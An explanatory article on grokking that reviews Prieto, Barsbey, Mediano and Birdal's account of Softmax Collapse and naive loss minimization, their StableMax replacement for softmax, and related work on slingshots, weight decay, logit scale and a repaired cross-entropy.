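# Naive loss minimization, StableMax and ⊥Grad: how Tolga Birdal and co-authors explain grokking

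## What is grokking, and how can rounding errors stop it?

Grokking is generalization that appears long after a neural network has fitted its training data perfectly. For thousands of training steps, the network gets every training example right but does no better than chance on unseen examples. Then, with no change in the training procedure, its accuracy on the unseen examples climbs to nearly 100%. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) on division modulo 97, using half of the possible problems for training. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely moved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up.

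*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* offers an explanation of this delay, and of why grokking often never happens unless something restrains the network's weights. Lucas Prieto, Melih Barsbey and joint senior authors Pedro Mediano and Tolga Birdal, all of Imperial College London, presented the paper at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Roughly, they claim that after a network has memorized its data, its outputs keep growing until they are so large that computer arithmetic rounds the learning signal away.

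The rounding part needs a few definitions. A classifier gives every class a raw score, called a logit. In arithmetic modulo 113 there are 113 classes, one for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. It is zero only when that probability is exactly 1, which finite logits cannot produce in exact arithmetic. Training lowers the loss using its gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each quantity. If p_k is the probability given to class k, the gradient with respect to that class's logit is p_k − 1 for the correct class and p_k for every wrong class. These gradients sum to zero, and each step pushes the correct logit up and the wrong logits down.

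### Why small training sets seem to need weight decay

Weight decay shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at every training step. It is a regularizer, a technique that discourages extreme solutions. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the number of examples a network needed to generalize, compared with most of the other changes to training they tried.

Later work made weight decay look close to indispensable. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all sums modulo 113. It generalized after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set) with weight decay, but only memorized the training sums without it. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), networks learning two modular operations at once grokked at every non-zero weight decay tried and never at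 zero. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found the same pattern for addition modulo 31, at least among the settings that let the network fit its training set.

Networks sometimes grok without weight decay, though. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network with 12,000 parameters grokked addition modulo 10 in 20% of runs with no weight decay, in 90% at a weight decay of 0.1, and in none at 1.0. The famous million-step division run by Power and colleagues also used no weight decay.

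The size of the training set also affects how long generalization takes. On a task of composing permutations, Power and colleagues found that when the training set held 25–30% of all examples, removing one more percentage point raised the median time to generalization by 40–50%. With enough data, a network can generalize without any regularizer. Prieto and colleagues therefore ask why regularization becomes crucial as the training set shrinks.

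Most of their experiments use arithmetic modulo 113, with 40% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries that are all zero except for a 1 in the position of that number. They also use sparse parity, in which the network must work out whether a few relevant bits in a longer binary string contain an odd or an even number of ones. This task has 2,000 strings, split evenly between training and testing. A third task uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, cut down to 200 training images. They train a plain network with two hidden layers of width 200 and a one-layer transformer with four attention heads. Training is full-batch, so every step uses the whole training set, and weight decay is zero unless they state otherwise.

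### How a sum rounds to one

Computers store most neural-network quantities as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The common float32 format keeps 24 binary digits. The next number it can hold after 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, or about 1.00000012, and anything in between is rounded to one of those two. If you add a small enough number to 1, you get 1 back, which is called an absorption error.

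Under the usual rule of rounding to the nearest number, an addend vanishes if it is no more than half the gap, or 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸). Prieto and colleagues give a slightly looser threshold of 2⁻²³, but addends between these two values are rounded up, so they still change the sum, though by an inexact amount. The discrepancy doesn't affect their argument.

To compute the softmax, standard software first subtracts the largest logit from all of them so that the exponentials don't overflow. Once the network has learned an example, the largest logit belongs to the correct class, so that class contributes exp(0) = 1 to the sum of exponentials and the wrong classes together contribute e⁻ᵐ. Here m is the logit margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the log-sum-exp of the others (the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials). In float32, the sum 1 + e⁻ᵐ rounds to exactly 1 once m passes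 24 × ln 2, about 16.6. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, put the corresponding threshold at 5.5 for bf16, a 16-bit format common in large-scale training, and at 36.7 for the 64-bit format float64.

Barron and colleagues use an example with three classes and logits of [9, −9, −9], where the first class is correct. Subtracting the maximum gives [0, −18, −18]. In the softmax sum, the correct class contributes 1 and each wrong class contributes e⁻¹⁸, about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Together the wrong classes add about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is so small that the sum rounds to exactly 1 in float32. The margin is 17.3, which is past the point where this rounding begins.

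| Quantity | Exact value | Standard float32 result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum in the softmax | 1.00000003 | 1 |
| Loss | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Gradient for the correct class | −3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Gradient for each wrong class | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Sum of the three gradients | 0 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse. The loss on the example is exactly zero, and the upward push on the correct logit is gone. The downward push on the wrong logits remains, because float32 can store 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ by itself and loses it only when adding it to 1. With logits of [8, −8, −8], the two wrong classes would add about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, and every entry in the table would still have the right sign.

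Prieto and colleagues' equation shows that collapse makes only the correct class's part of an example's gradient zero, though in places they write as if the whole gradient vanished. They acknowledge that weights feeding the wrong classes can still change, and the gradients that remain turn out to matter a good deal.

### What happens to test accuracy when collapse begins

To connect collapse with grokking, Prieto and colleagues trained the two-hidden-layer network on modular addition without regularization, computed the softmax at several precisions, and recorded the fraction of training examples that had collapsed at every epoch. Test accuracy stopped rising when collapse began. Collapse began earlier in float32 than in float64, and earlier still in float16, which also left test accuracy lower. It also began earlier with smaller training sets. With the larger sets, the network made real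 progress before it stalled, but with 40% of the pairs, collapse began before test accuracy had risen at all, so the network memorized the training examples and never grokked.

The comparison between precisions is the convincing evidence, because changing the number format of the softmax moves the stopping point while the data and architecture stay the same. An earlier stall on a smaller training set proves little, because training-set size changes many things at once and generalization takes longer on less data whether or not anything rounds to zero.

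But switching to float64 did not make the network trained on 40% of the pairs grok. The extra precision has a limited effect because the remainder shrinks exponentially with the margin. Going from 24 binary digits to 53 only raises the margin at which rounding erases the remainder from 16.6 to 36.7. For the 40% setting, the evidence that rounding errors prevent grokking therefore has to come from other interventions, chiefly StableMax, the replacement for softmax that Prieto and colleagues propose.

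They found a similar pattern on MNIST. When they scaled the network's weights up by 100, nearly all training examples were in collapse from the start. Without weight decay, the network stayed there and didn't improve further. With weight decay, the weights shrank, the share of collapsed examples fell from 100%, and test accuracy jumped. This fits the account, but weight decay does more than lower the logits, so the result isn't strong evidence on its own.

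A more direct test induces something like collapse in a network that is on its way to generalizing. From epoch 6000 onward, Prieto and colleagues multiplied the correct class's logit by zero at every step. This cut off the gradient to that logit, and generalization stopped, much as it does in the ordinary float32 runs. But the intervention also changes the forward pass, the computation of the outputs. In the example above, it would turn [9, −9, −9] into [0, −9, −9], so the loss would no longer be zero and the gradients for the wrong classes would be about 8,000 times larger than in a real collapse. A cleaner test would leave the logits alone and delete only the correct class's gradient. The experiment shows that a network can stop generalizing when it loses the gradient that raises the correct logit, but under harsher conditions than rounding creates.

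Most of these runs use AdamW, a version of the adaptive optimizer Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running average of how large that weight's gradients have recently been. Collapse also stopped grokking when Prieto and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which keeps no such averages. They could not use plain SGD, because the gradients became so small that subtracting them left many weights unchanged, another absorption error, this time in the weight update. So they divided the learning rate by the size of the gradient to keep the steps from becoming too small.

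Their appendix also includes a result that suggests learning doesn't always stop when the loss reaches zero. With a simple reimplementation of PyTorch's log-softmax routine, networks kept learning after the loss had reached exactly zero, and they did better on grokking tasks than with the official routine. Prieto and colleagues regard this as a quirk of how PyTorch calculates gradients, and learning did eventually stop with the reimplementation too.

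### Slingshots, or what can happen after collapse

Growing logits do not always stop learning when the optimizer is adaptive, although Prieto and colleagues write in their abstract that this growth leads to collapse, "stopping learning altogether".

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, had already described a cycle they called a slingshot, which appears in long training runs without weight decay. After the network fits its training data, the weights of its last layer grow quickly. The training loss then spikes, the weights level off, and the cycle repeats. Slingshots appeared with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp (another adaptive optimizer), but never with SGD. Without explicit regularization, grokking occurred almost exclusively at the onset of slingshots. Adam uses a small constant, epsilon, that limits how much it can magnify a tiny gradient. When they raised epsilon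 to 10⁻⁵, both the slingshots and the grokking disappeared, and the network had not generalized after 500,000 steps.

Nanda and colleagues found an early hint that rounding was involved when they produced slingshots in a one-layer transformer by lowering the precision of the loss calculation. They also pointed out that many of their networks grokked with weight decay and had no slingshots, so grokking doesn't require them. Prieto and colleagues suspected that slingshots help by keeping a network out of full collapse, but left the causal question open.

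Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) answer this in *Grokking or Glitching?*, starting from the gradients that remain after collapse. The last layer of a classifier has one vector of weights per class. When the gradients sum to zero, the average of these vectors does not change. After collapse, only the downward pushes remain, and the average drifts away from the average of the features, the activations that feed the last layer. The features in turn drift away from the average weight vector. Each drift strengthens the other, and both averages grow exponentially as long as the probability left on the wrong classes stays roughly constant.

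Eventually this growth brings some examples' margins back below the cliff, and the correct class's gradient abruptly returns. Adam's running averages have adjusted to gradients of around 3 × 10⁻⁹, but the returning ones exceed 10⁻⁷, so its steps become much larger. Liu and colleagues calculated that a typical step should jump to about 4 × 10⁻⁴, and they measured steps of that size at the spike, up from about 10⁻⁵ before it. Many weights change by this much at once, and the predictions become nearly random.

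The evidence for this mechanism is good. Converting only the logits and the loss calculation to float64, with the weights still in float32, removed the spikes. So did subtracting the mean from the logit gradients so that they summed to zero again. Liu and colleagues also switched from Adam to plain gradient descent when the loss reached zero, using a learning rate of 100,000 to imitate Adam's magnified steps. A spike appeared at about the same epoch, and the network never recovered. Spikes appeared in all 20 runs with four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. A fifth kind, ResNet18, had none. They attribute this to the probability on its wrong classes falling too fast for the feedback to build up.

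The most important result for grokking is on modular division, where each spike brought a step up in test accuracy, which reached 100% after 500,000 steps. (Liu and colleagues' table of settings lists 100,000 steps for these experiments.) A network whose examples have collapsed can evidently still learn the task through the disruption that the collapse causes. Liu and colleagues suggest that the spikes push the network out of its current solution and let it resume training from a better point. They offer much less evidence for this interpretation than for the cause of the spikes.

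Other experiments suggest that the effect of a spike is unpredictable. Barron and colleagues compared ordinary cross-entropy with a repaired version that avoids the rounding error. On the task a² + b² modulo 97, without weight decay, a single spike around step 1,250 cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%, while the repaired version continued smoothly to 85%. They think spikes seem helpful when a network without weight decay applies layer normalization, a rescaling of activations, just before its output layer, because a sudden growth in the weights then makes later steps relatively smaller, like a cut in the learning rate. This may be right for some networks, but it probably doesn't explain Liu and colleagues' result, because they switched layer normalization off in their main division experiments.

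In one case, the run with rounding errors grokked and the more precise one did not. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, trained networks on addition modulo 59 while holding the overall size of the weights fixed. At the largest size, 31% of examples collapsed in float32 and the network grokked after about 25,000 steps, while the float64 version had not grokked by step 60,000. Truong treats the float32 transition as spurious and leaves it out of the main analysis, which is reasonable for Truong's purposes, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the view that collapse can only hinder grokking.

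The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the abstract. Collapse removes the gradient that pushes toward the correct answer, and in Prieto and colleagues' runs, test accuracy stalls when this happens. The remaining gradients keep moving the weights, and under Adam they can cause a spike that helps or hurts depending on the setup.

Collapse also occurs outside toy problems. Liu and colleagues trained a language model with 110 million parameters on web text, again without weight decay and with the loss computed in float32. Of the roughly 130,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each training step, about 4,000 had a loss of exactly zero. These were highly predictable, such as the "org" in "example.org". After 100,000 steps, the model's average logit was 183 with the float32 loss but 498 with a float64 loss, which is more precise. Liu and colleagues attribute this growth to the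 very uneven frequencies of words, which can pull features and output weights in a common direction even without rounding. They think the rounding error was partly limiting the growth.

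## What is naive loss minimization, and does it explain the delay?

Rounding errors matter only once the logits are large, so Prieto and colleagues also need to explain why logits keep growing after the network gets every training example right. They argue that scaling up the logits is then the easiest way left to lower the loss. They call this naive loss minimization (NLM) and say it causes both collapse and the long delay before generalization.

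Let θ stand for all the weights and f(θ; x) for the logits that the network computes from an input x. A change d in the weights is an NLM direction if it lowers the training loss and if, for some number c above 1,

f(θ + d; x) = c · f(θ; x) for every input x.

The same c multiplies every logit, so the largest logit stays the largest and no prediction changes, on the training set or anywhere else.

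To see why this lowers the loss, write the cross-entropy loss on one example in terms of the gaps between the correct class's logit z_y and the other logits:

loss = log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(−(z_y − z_j)))

If the network classifies the example correctly, all the gaps are positive. Multiplying the logits by c then widens the gaps, which shrinks every exponential and so lowers the loss. On a misclassified example, at least one gap is negative, so scaling can raise the loss. Once training accuracy reaches 100%, no misclassified examples remain, and scaling always lowers the training loss.

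If the logits are [8, −8, −8] and the first class is correct, multiplying them by 9/8 gives [9, −9, −9], the collapsed example from the previous section. This scaling doesn't change the network's answer, but in exact arithmetic it lowers the loss about sevenfold, from 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.0 × 10⁻⁸. It also raises the margin from 15.3 to 17.3, past the float32 threshold of 16.6.

In many networks, the weights themselves point in an NLM direction. Consider a network with three layers of weights, no biases, and ReLU activations, which keep positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Multiply every weight by 1.1. The first layer's outputs grow by a factor of 1.1, and ReLU passes that factor on. The second layer now has larger inputs and larger weights, so its outputs grow by 1.1² = 1.21, and the logits grow by 1.1³ = 1.331. This property is called positive homogeneity. With L layers,

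f(cθ; x) = c^L · f(θ; x).

Increasing all the weights by a fraction α therefore multiplies all the logits by (1 + α)^L. In a three-layer network, a 4% increase is enough to move the logits from [8, −8, −8] to [9, −9, −9].

### Do the updates really follow the weights?

This derivation doesn't hold for networks with biases, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. If you multiply every weight and bias by 1.1, the second layer's weighted sum grows by a factor of 1.21 but its bias grows by a factor of only 1.1, so the logits no longer all grow by the same factor. But multiplying only the last layer's weights and biases by 1.125 still multiplies every logit by exactly 1.125. Prieto and colleagues point out that the last layer is homogeneous in every network they tested, so each of them has an NLM direction.

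To test whether training follows the NLM direction, they measured the cosine similarity between that direction and the updates, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It rose quickly once the networks had fitted their training data, reaching 0.9 in the output layers. Networks with biases behaved much like those without. In the transformer, alignment was strongest in the matrices that read in the inputs and produce the logits, and weaker but still substantial in the matrices between them.

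A similarity of 0.9 isn't due to chance. The output layer of their plain network has 200 × 113 = 22,600 weights, and a random direction in a space that large would typically have a similarity below 0.01. But an update with a similarity of 0.9 still has a perpendicular component about 44% as long as the update itself, and that component can change what the network computes, so alignment alone doesn't explain why useful change takes so long.

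NLM also requires a network that has memorized its data, so Prieto and colleagues tried making memorization harder. They replaced the one-hot vector for each of the 113 numbers with a distinct random string of 14 bits, which cut the input for a pair of numbers from 226 entries to 28. Numbers that share bits also share weights in the first layer, whereas with one-hot inputs every number has its own. With the new inputs, training and test accuracy rose together without any regularization.

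This shows that the delay doesn't come from modular addition itself. It is weaker evidence for NLM, because the change also shrinks the first layer from 45,200 weights to 5,600. Any theory in which networks initially learn to memorize faster than they learn to generalize would predict the same outcome.

### The same growth in proofs about margins

Theorists knew about gradients that align with the weights before anyone connected them with grokking. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) studied what happens after a homogeneous network has fitted its data. They took the smallest gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit across the training set, and divided it by the weight norm raised to the power L. Scaling the weights leaves this normalized margin unchanged, so only a change in their direction can increase it.

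Their proof splits the motion of the weights into a part along the current weights, which changes their length ρ, and a part at right angles, which changes their direction u. For a smoothed version γ of the normalized margin, and for infinitesimally small training steps, they show that

d(log γ)/dt ≥ L · ‖du/dt‖² / (d(log ρ)/dt).

The right-hand side is never negative, so once the loss is low enough, any change in the weight vector's direction widens the margin. They also prove that the vector's length grows forever and that its direction approaches one that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximal margin. They left networks with biases as an open problem, although the margin also rose in their experiments on such networks.

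In exact arithmetic, the growth that Prieto and colleagues call naive happens alongside a slow search for a better solution. They accept this but argue that rounding errors end the search early.

The search is slow. By Lyu and Li's rates, the loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/T, where T is training time, so the margin grows roughly as log T. Doubling the margin therefore requires squaring the training time.

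In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 97 with plain gradient descent and cross-entropy. With a weight decay of 10⁻⁴, the network fitted the training set within a million steps and generalized at around ten million. Without weight decay, test accuracy climbed gradually as training time went from 10¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

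Liu and colleagues cite this as an estimate of about 10¹⁰⁰ steps, which isn't quite right, because the figure is a sum of learning rates. Lyu, Jin and colleagues increased the learning rate as the loss fell, and the figure marks only the start of the climb. At the constant learning rate of 0.002 that they used with weight decay, reaching that point would take about 5 × 10¹⁰² steps.

Under the logarithmic rule, these times correspond to margins of very roughly 230 at the start of the climb and 23,000 at the end. Both are far past even the float64 threshold of 36.7, so on this task plain gradient descent with the standard loss would collapse long before it generalized. I find it hard to see how Prieto and colleagues could be wrong about this case, but nobody trains this way in practice.

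The hypothesis of Birdal and co-authors implies that plain gradient descent should eventually generalize if one prevents collapse and waits long enough. They couldn't demonstrate this directly because of the same vanishing updates that ruled out plain SGD in their other experiments.

Real networks also grow faster than the proofs allow. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the excess growth in image classifiers to rounding errors, which produce the same drift in average weights and features that they found causes slingshots. When they removed the average weight vector from the last layer of an image network, its late growth slowed substantially. This drift isn't NLM, because it adds the same amount to every logit instead of multiplying them. It also starts after collapse, so some of the growth late in training is an effect of collapse and not its cause.

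### Weight decay and mean-squared error

NLM offers an explanation of why weight decay works and why it takes effect late. Weight decay shrinks each weight in proportion to its size, which moves the network in exactly the opposite direction to NLM. For SGD, this is equivalent to adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where λ is the weight decay strength.

Suppose a network with margin m enlarges all its weights by a small fraction α. Its loss is about e⁻ᵐ, and falls by roughly α · L · m · e⁻ᵐ. The penalty rises by α · λ‖θ‖². At first the loss falls by more than the penalty rises, so the weights grow. But the fall in loss shrinks exponentially with the margin, and once it equals the rise in the penalty, only a change in the weights' direction can lower the total. Prieto and colleagues saw this pattern in training, where the classification loss first fell while the penalty rose, and later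 both fell together.

They use the same reasoning to explain why L1 regularization, which pulls every weight toward zero by the same amount, is less reliable. NLM enlarges big weights more than small ones, so a uniform pull can be too weak for the big ones.

Adam changes this balance because it keeps its steps large even when gradients are tiny. Barron and colleagues studied this on addition modulo 31, using their repaired cross-entropy to keep rounding from interfering. With weight decay, margins levelled off near log(1/ε), where ε is Adam's small constant; this is 18.4 for the usual ε of 10⁻⁸. When they used a close relative of Adam with ε set to zero, the margin kept growing despite weight decay until it reached about 81, where the gradients became too small to store. Without weight decay, margins rose past log(1/ε). So under Adam, both weight decay and a nonzero ε are needed to limit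 the logits.

The repaired networks still grokked with weight decay, sooner than the ordinary ones on all five random seeds. Rounding lengthened the delay in these runs but didn't cause it.

Other theories explain the delay under weight decay without any growth in the logits. Lyu, Jin and colleagues consider a network whose initial weights are larger than usual by a factor α. Under weak weight decay of strength λ, the weights shrink as αe^(−λt) while their direction barely changes, and the network fits its training data without learning new features. At a time of about (1/λ) log α, the weights have shrunk to ordinary size and their direction begins to change. Lyu, Jin and colleagues prove that this switch is sharp. Musat (2025) argues in *The Geometry of Grokking* that after memorization, gradient descent effectively minimizes the size of the weights while keeping the loss at zero, and proves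 this for vanishingly small learning rates and weight decay.

The scale of the network matters both in these theories and in the NLM account. They differ on whether weight decay mainly stops a harmful process or selects a better solution.

Mean-squared error is a useful comparison because it gives the network no incentive to scale up its outputs, which would overshoot the fixed target values. Prieto and colleagues think this is why earlier researchers saw shallow networks grok without regularization under this loss. But in the same settings, networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize, and multiplying the outputs by a constant didn't help at any value they tried. NLM can't be the obstacle in those deeper networks, so something else must also be able to prevent grokking.

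### Do large logits cause the delay?

Truong ran the best independent test of this. He or she trained a small network on addition modulo 59 or 97, using cross-entropy, AdamW and a weight decay of 1.0. From step 500 onward, Truong rescaled the weights after every step to hold their overall size, or norm, at a chosen value. Raising that value by 15% made grokking take 3.4 times as long.

But larger weights also produce larger logits, so Truong separated the two with a temperature, a fixed number that divides the logits before they enter the loss. The logit scale below is the average length of the logit vector after this division, measured when the network groks. Times are medians over 12 seeds.

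| Weight norm | Temperature | Logit scale, mod 59 | Steps to grok, mod 59 | Logit scale, mod 97 | Steps to grok, mod 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.0 | 23.9 | 3,675 | 31.7 | 1,775 |
| 15% higher | 1.0 | 34.3 | 12,600 | 43.0 | 6,050 |
| 15% higher | 1.5 | 23.1 | 4,700 | 31.5 | 2,188 |
| 15% higher | 1.7 | 20.9 | 3,450 | 29.1 | 1,762 |

Using a temperature to return the logit scale to its baseline value, with the weights still 15% larger, removed 83% of the added delay for modulus 59 and 89% for modulus 97. The temperature barely changed memorization time, so it didn't just speed up training overall.

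This is strong evidence that large logits delay grokking under cross-entropy, even without rounding. Truong audited the modulus-59 runs and found no collapse at the 15% setting, where float32 and float64 runs took nearly the same time to grok. The earlier case, in which only the partly collapsed float32 run grokked, used a norm 25% above baseline. There, large logits held back the float64 run, and collapse, if anything, shortened the delay.

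However, Truong's runs show that a network can be slow to generalize even when its weights aren't growing. The baseline network for modulus 59 memorized its training set by step 175 and needed another 3,500 steps to generalize, although the clamp held its norm fixed for nearly all of that time. Continued growth of the whole weight vector therefore can't explain this delay. Some layers could still grow while others shrank, so the clamp doesn't rule out all scaling. A more direct test is to remove the part of each update that lies along the weights, as ⊥Grad does.

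Under mean-squared error, raising the norm still made grokking take 1.7 to 1.9 times as long, even though the targets held the logit scale almost constant. Truong doesn't identify the cause.

### Small logits are not enough

Prieto and colleagues also added a penalty on the size of the logits to the loss, and this produced grokking without weight decay. They take such results as evidence that gradient descent generalizes on these tasks by default unless collapse stops it.

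The penalty may also succeed by changing the solution that training heads toward. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) analyses a linear classifier that overfits without a penalty on its logits but groks with one. The delay grows without limit as the penalty approaches zero. In this model, the penalty leads training to a different solution, rather than only removing an obstacle to the one it was already approaching. Lyu, Jin and colleagues construct a case of "misgrokking", in which a network first generalizes perfectly and then, after much longer training, suddenly gets worse. Whether more training helps depends on the task and on the solution that the optimizer favours late in training.

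Howe (2026) gives a more direct example in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*. He trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, with weight decay, and added a second loss that pulls together the network's internal representations of inputs in the same group. The second loss also kept the logits soft, so the network's confidence stayed around 0.6 to 0.7 instead of approaching 1.

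When the groups contained examples with the same sum, 22 of 30 runs generalized within 50,000 epochs. When they contained examples with the same difference, a − b, 14 of 15 did. Grouping by difference is wrong for addition, but a network needs the same periodic features of a and b to represent a difference as it does to represent a sum. With random groups of the same sizes, none of the 20 runs generalized.

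Howe then trained networks with cross-entropy alone while forcing their weight norms to follow those of the same-sum runs. Their logits grew to around 10,000 and none of the 15 networks generalized, which fits the view that oversized logits are harmful. The results with random groups are harder to interpret because a network can satisfy the added loss only by memorizing, so that loss worked against generalization. These results can't isolate the effect of small logits, but they show that keeping logits small doesn't guarantee generalization.

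## How does StableMax avoid the rounding error, and what does it leave unsolved?

Softmax collapses because the exponential turns a gap of 18 between two logits into a factor of e¹⁸, or about 66 million. StableMax still divides each class's term by the sum of all the terms, but it replaces the exponential with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0

s(x) = 1 / (1 − x) if x < 0

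StableMax(z)_k = s(z_k) / Σ_j s(z_j)

Like the exponential, s is always positive and increasing, so a larger logit still gets a larger probability. The rest of the cross-entropy loss stays the same.

For the same logits, [9, −9, −9], s(9) is 10 and s(−9) is 0.1, so the terms add up to 10.2 and the correct class gets a probability of 10/10.2, or about 0.980. The loss is about 0.02. The gradient for the correct logit is about −0.002, roughly 64,000 times as large as softmax's in exact arithmetic. Float32 rounds neither the loss nor the gradient to zero.

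Prieto and colleagues prove that StableMax is the same thing as softmax applied to compressed logits. Before the softmax, each logit x passes through

g(x) = log(x + 1) if x ≥ 0

g(x) = −log(1 − x) if x < 0

The proof is short, because exponentiating g(x) gives s(x). In the example, the compressed logits are about [2.3, −2.3, −2.3], and their margin is 3.9, far below the float32 threshold of 16.6.

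But scaling up the logits still lowers the StableMax loss. If the network multiplies its logits by ten, to [90, −90, −90], the loss falls from 0.02 to about 0.00024. The compressed margin rises from 3.9 to 8.3, whereas the ordinary softmax margin would rise from 17.3 to 179. For logits of the form [a, −a, −a], float32 starts to round away the wrong classes' terms in the sum only when a reaches several thousand. StableMax therefore delays collapse considerably but doesn't prevent it, and it doesn't stop naive loss minimization.

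### StableMax also changes what the network learns from

Adding the same number to every logit leaves softmax's probabilities unchanged, but it changes StableMax's. For example, the logits [20, 2, 2] are [9, −9, −9] with 11 added to each, but StableMax gives the correct class a probability of 0.78 for the first set and 0.98 for the second. Scaling up [20, 2, 2], by however large a multiplier, never raises that probability above 20/24, or about 0.83. To go further, the network has to lower the wrong logits relative to the correct one, which naive loss minimization can't do.

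StableMax also changes how much each training example counts. Under softmax, an example's gradient shrinks exponentially as its margin grows, so the examples with the smallest margins soon dominate. Under StableMax, the gradient for logits [a, −a, −a] shrinks only as the inverse cube of a + 1, so examples the network has already learned well continue to affect the weights.

StableMax changes the loss as well as avoiding the rounding error, which complicates its use as evidence. If a network groks with StableMax but not with softmax, either difference may be the reason.

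### Grokking while the weights grow

The main test used the two-hidden-layer network trained on 40% of the pairs modulo 113 without regularization, a setting where even a float64 softmax had not helped. With StableMax, the network grokked. Prieto and colleagues report the same result on three common grokking tasks, including sparse parity.

The weight norm of the StableMax networks rose substantially while they generalized. Under weight decay the norm usually falls, and some earlier explanations of grokking treated that fall as central. According to one, a network generalizes when its norm enters a narrow "Goldilocks" range. The StableMax runs show that a network can grok without shrinking its weights, though they don't show that the norm is irrelevant.

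*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes an independent case in which a network without weight decay grokked while its weight norm rose continuously, but much later lost the ability to generalize. With a weight decay of just 0.01, test accuracy stayed high. Rising weights may therefore allow a network to find a good solution but still make it harder to keep that solution.

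The StableMax networks also seem to find the same kind of solution as other grokked networks. Nanda and colleagues showed that a grokked transformer adds numbers using a few periodic functions, and described a "cleanup" phase in which weight decay removes what the network had memorized. Prieto and colleagues looked at the output layer of a network that grokked with StableMax and without weight decay, and found a similar concentration on a few frequencies. They call these results "very superficial", which is fair, since they didn't work out what the rest of the network computes.

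Independent tests of StableMax are scarce. In *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025) trained transformers with softmax, StableMax and a third alternative, but averaged the grokking times over all three, so the effect of StableMax can't be isolated from those averages.

### Other replacements that Prieto and colleagues tried

If StableMax works because it grows slowly, other slowly growing functions should work too. Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential with the first terms of its Taylor series, 1 + x + x²/2. This polynomial rises again as x falls below −1, so they first subtracted the smallest logit from every logit. The logits [9, −9, −9] then become [18, 0, 0], and the correct class gets a probability of 0.989.

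The Taylor version led to grokking faster than either StableMax or the penalty on logit size discussed earlier. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to the gradient also flowing through the subtraction, which has the side effect of restraining the logits much as an explicit penalty would. They therefore prefer StableMax as the cleaner experiment.

Temperature scaling did worse than StableMax. Birdal and his co-authors divided the logits by 100,000 before the softmax, which only delayed collapse because the network could still lower its loss by making the logits larger. Truong's far smaller temperatures sped up grokking, but in those runs a clamp on the weight norm kept the network from compensating with larger weights.

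The label smoothing result is the hardest to reconcile with their hypothesis. Label smoothing sets the target for the correct class slightly below 1 and the targets for the others slightly above 0, so logits that are too large raise the loss. This prevented collapse, but the network generalized only partly. Prieto and colleagues blame an extra bias that label smoothing introduces, and they may be right. But they also use StableMax to argue that gradient descent groks by default unless collapse stops it, and the label smoothing result means that this claim must at least be limited to suitable loss functions.

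### Repairing softmax instead of replacing it

It turns out that you can remove the rounding error without changing the loss at all. Barron and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, published such a repair in October 2026. For an example with margin m, standard software computes the correct class's gradient as

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ) − 1

and their version computes it as

−e⁻ᵐ / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The two expressions are algebraically equal. In the standard one, a tiny e⁻ᵐ is lost to rounding when the computer adds it to 1, so subtracting 1 leaves zero. In the repaired one, the denominator still rounds to 1, but the result stays accurate because e⁻ᵐ also appears by itself in the numerator. The repaired code computes the loss with log1p, a library function that calculates log(1 + x) accurately for tiny x. On [9, −9, −9], it returns the true loss and gradients that sum to zero. It remains accurate up to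 a margin of about 88, where e⁻ᵐ becomes too small for float32 to store.

The first published code for the new softmax also had a bug. Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, listed properties that a correct softmax must have, such as gradients that sum to zero, and used a program to search for inputs that violate them. The search showed that the code returned invalid gradients ("not a number") when every logit but the largest was effectively minus infinity. This happens routinely in language models, which mask later words by setting their attention logits to minus infinity. A small change in how the code uses log1p fixed the bug, and Barron and colleagues have since corrected their code. They say that an "over-eager" AI agent introduced the bug while simplifying the code for publication, and that their experiments used a version without it.

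They compared the repair with StableMax and ordinary cross-entropy on addition modulo 31. A one-layer transformer trained on half of the pairs for 10,000 epochs, with a weight decay of 1 and three values of Adam's constant ε. In float32, average test accuracy was

- 99.0 to 100.0% with the repaired cross-entropy,
- 95.6 to 97.3% with StableMax,
- 94.3 to 96.5% with ordinary cross-entropy.

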